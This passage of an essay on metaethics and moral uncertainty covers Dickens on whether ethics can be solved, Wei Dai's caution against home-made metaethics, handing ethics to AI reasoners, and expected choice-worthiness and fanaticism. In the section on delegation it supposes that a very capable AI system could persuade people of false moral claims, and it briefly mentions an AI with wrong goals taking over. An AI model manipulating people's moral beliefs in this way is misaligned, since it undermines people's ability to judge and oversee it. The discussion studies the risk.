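Answers would help, but they may settle less than Dickens thinks. On person-affecting views, we should benefit people who exist (or will exist anyway) but have no similar reason to create new happy people. Dickens argues that if personal identity has no deep basis, creating a person is equivalent to changing an existing person's life, so these views must be false. This argument assumes the bridge principle that a distinction matters morally only if it is metaphysically deep. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can reject that principle. The distinction between married and single people is not metaphysically deep, for example, but most people think marriage creates obligations.

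Other disagreements might be resolved by showing people that their preferences are inconsistent. People often give more readily to one identified person than to a large anonymous group. Dickens imagines that Alice can either help one identified person or spend the same money helping that person and several others, without learning who any of them are. She would surely prefer the second. This is a good argument, but it persuades Alice by revealing a conflict between her preferences, so it wouldn't persuade someone whose preferences don't conflict.

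Dickens also lists four claims that no investigation seems able to support or refute:

- Pleasure is good and suffering is bad.
- Only experiences are good or bad.
- Other people's experiences matter, not just one's own.
- All beings' experiences matter equally.

Dickens considers the first and third claims widely accepted, but can't explain why they are true. Many people reject the other two. One reader would rather have a true picture of the world than be deceived, even if the experiences were equally pleasant, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. Dickens also infers from the fourth that we should maximise total welfare, but this doesn't follow, because someone who maximises average welfare can also count every being's experiences equally.

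These four claims cover much of the disagreement in this subject, so much would remain unsettled even if every factual question were answered. Dickens also acknowledges that we have no theory of what makes an argument for a moral claim good. Peter Singer's arguments persuaded many people, including Dickens, to give equal consideration to everyone's interests, but we don't know whether people are right to be convinced by such arguments.

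Dickens finds it plausible that humanity could solve ethics within 50 to 100 years even without advanced AI, although the public might take longer to catch up with philosophers. Some evidence for progress is that 23 of the 41 philosophical thought experiments on a Wikipedia list date from 1960 or later. But 20 of those 23 date from before 1990. That may be because people need decades to recognise a good thought experiment, but the list still gives little reason to think that progress is speeding up.

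### Wei Dai on home-made metaethics

Wei Dai is much less confident, partly because of an experience in cryptography. As an intern at a software company, Dai had to examine a random number generator invented by someone in another department. Dai had no training in this kind of code-breaking but quickly found a way to break the generator, and the inventor gave it up. Cryptographers learn from many such failures not to trust their own inventions, hence the saying "don't roll your own crypto".

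In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai argues that philosophers need the same caution but rarely get such a clear lesson. A critic can usually show only that a theory has a strange consequence, which its supporter can accept, as a defender of Maximising can accept that the surgeon should kill.

Dai objects to staking something important on a metaethical theory, not to inventing one. For example, an AI that follows human values might pursue the wrong things if moral realism is true, and an AI that searches for objective moral truths might do something terrible in their name if realism is false. Dai would prefer designs that lead to an acceptable outcome under every metaethical view that people now find plausible. Such designs would be valuable but may not exist, since people who hold these views can also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable.

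A reader complained that the analogy is incomplete. Software engineers who don't write their own cryptography can use established algorithms that have survived years of attacks, and no metaethical theory has a comparable record. Dai replied that overconfidence is a problem in both fields. That problem is a fair reason to be less certain, but it doesn't settle what to do instead. Waiting for more research also has consequences, which different moral theories will judge differently.

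In the draft *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Dai points out that every proposed solution to metaethics is controversial. A commenter in the same discussion thinks that morality is "under-defined" rather than unsolved. On that view, there may be several equally good ways to make our moral ideas precise, and looking for the single correct one is a mistake. Even so, some ways of reflecting could be clearly bad. Another commenter, an anti-realist, worries that people who reflect with the help of AI will fall into traps, even though there may be no single correct conclusion for them to reach.

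### Handing the problem to better reasoners

One response to Dai is that humans could build trustworthy AI systems that are better at philosophy than they are, and ask them to solve ethics. Such a system could start without the right moral theory, but it would need to understand that by "good" we don't mean whatever we believe today, and that we want it to correct our mistakes. People already delegate in this way when they ask a doctor to make them healthy, even though they can't define health.

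The most serious problem is that we might not be able to tell a good answer from a persuasive one. A patient can tell whether a treatment has made her feel better, and the Lean kernel can check a proof that no human could follow. If a system argues that we should adopt Maximising, we can check whether the argument is valid, but we have to judge its moral premises by whether they convince us, and a very capable reasoner might be able to convince us of almost anything.

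Suppose a moral claim is as likely as not to be true, and that the system could convince us of it 90% of the time whether or not it was true. Being convinced would then leave the probability at 50%. If the system could instead convince us of 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, being convinced would raise the probability to 75%. To find out which kind of system we had, we would need to know which of its moral claims were true.

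We could ask the system to argue for the opposite conclusion. If both arguments convinced us, we would learn not to trust our reactions. We could also consult several systems, but if they had all learned from the same human writing, their agreement might only reflect what people already believe. A record of honesty about mathematics and science would be some evidence that a system wasn't trying to deceive us. It would be weaker evidence that the system was good at ethics, because an honest system can still be wrong.

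Dai also raises the problem of whose values the system should start from. People's moral views often change because they compete for status, and to them the change feels like moral progress. In China, respect for one's parents once became so extreme that people considered it exemplary to cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a healing broth for a sick parent. It isn't clear what it would mean to help someone whose values can change like this, particularly if they have no interest in philosophy. Dai fears that if the system simply gives such people more power, the result could be as bad as a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals.

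### Acting without a solution

The doctor has to treat her patients before anyone solves ethics, so she might look for a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Sometimes the uncertainty does little harm. Dickens imagines someone unsure whether we should fill the universe with happy beings or preserve humanity, in whatever numbers. We could almost completely achieve both goals by reserving a small part of the universe for humans. This doesn't work when the two goals are to maximize different things.

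Suppose the doctor gives Maximising a probability of 55% and Worst-off 45%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several rules she could use. The simplest, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow the most probable theory, so she should concentrate the medicine on Ana. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. If someone is 51% sure that animals of some species don't matter morally, the rule permits causing those animals enormous suffering for a tiny human benefit.

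*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues that, where possible, we should weight what is at stake under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose a doctor assigns a probability of 0.55 to a theory that maximizes total welfare and 0.45 to one that gives priority to the worst-off patient. Concentrating the medicine produces 2 more units of total welfare, and dividing it leaves the worst-off patient with 3 more. If the units are comparable across the two theories, concentrating scores 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 and dividing scores 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the doctor should divide the medicine.

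However, the two theories don't imply that a unit of total welfare matters as much as a unit for the worst-off patient. If a unit of total welfare matters twice as much, concentrating the medicine scores higher, at 2.2. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available acts as equally large on every theory. With only two acts, this always favors the one that is better on the more probable theory, so the doctor should concentrate the medicine. But the method gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a catastrophic one, and over a series of choices it can lead to a result that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously.

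Many moral theories don't assign numbers to acts. A Kantian may hold that murder and lying are both wrong without holding that murder is ten times as wrong. If the theories only rank acts, the doctor could treat each one as a voter, but then she would face the problems Arrow found with voting.

Small probabilities also cause trouble. Suppose the doctor gives a one in a million chance to a theory on which dividing the medicine is a trillion units worse than concentrating it. The expected loss from dividing it is a million units, which outweighs everything else she believes. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) calls this the problem of fanaticism and notes that the rule inherits it from ordinary expected value theory. The doctor could ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. She could put an upper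 limit on how much anything matters, but then saving one more life would count for less merely because she had already saved others.

Some rules for combining ethical theories can choose one act over another that every theory prefers. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies rules that let the context change how much weight each theory gets, and proves that a class of them violates unanimity in this way. For example, suppose one theory scores act A at 5 and act B at 6, while another scores them at 1 and 2. Both theories favour B. But if the context leads us to judge A mostly by the first theory and B mostly by the second, A gets about 5 and B about 2, so we choose A.

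The doctor may also be uncertain which of these rules to follow. She would then need a rule for choosing between rules, and could be uncertain about that one too. Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules at higher and higher levels eventually agree about what to do. If those assumptions fail, she can still rely on the cases where the theories agree. Maximising and Worst-off both imply that she shouldn't pour the medicine down the sink, and any rule that implied otherwise would be a bad rule.
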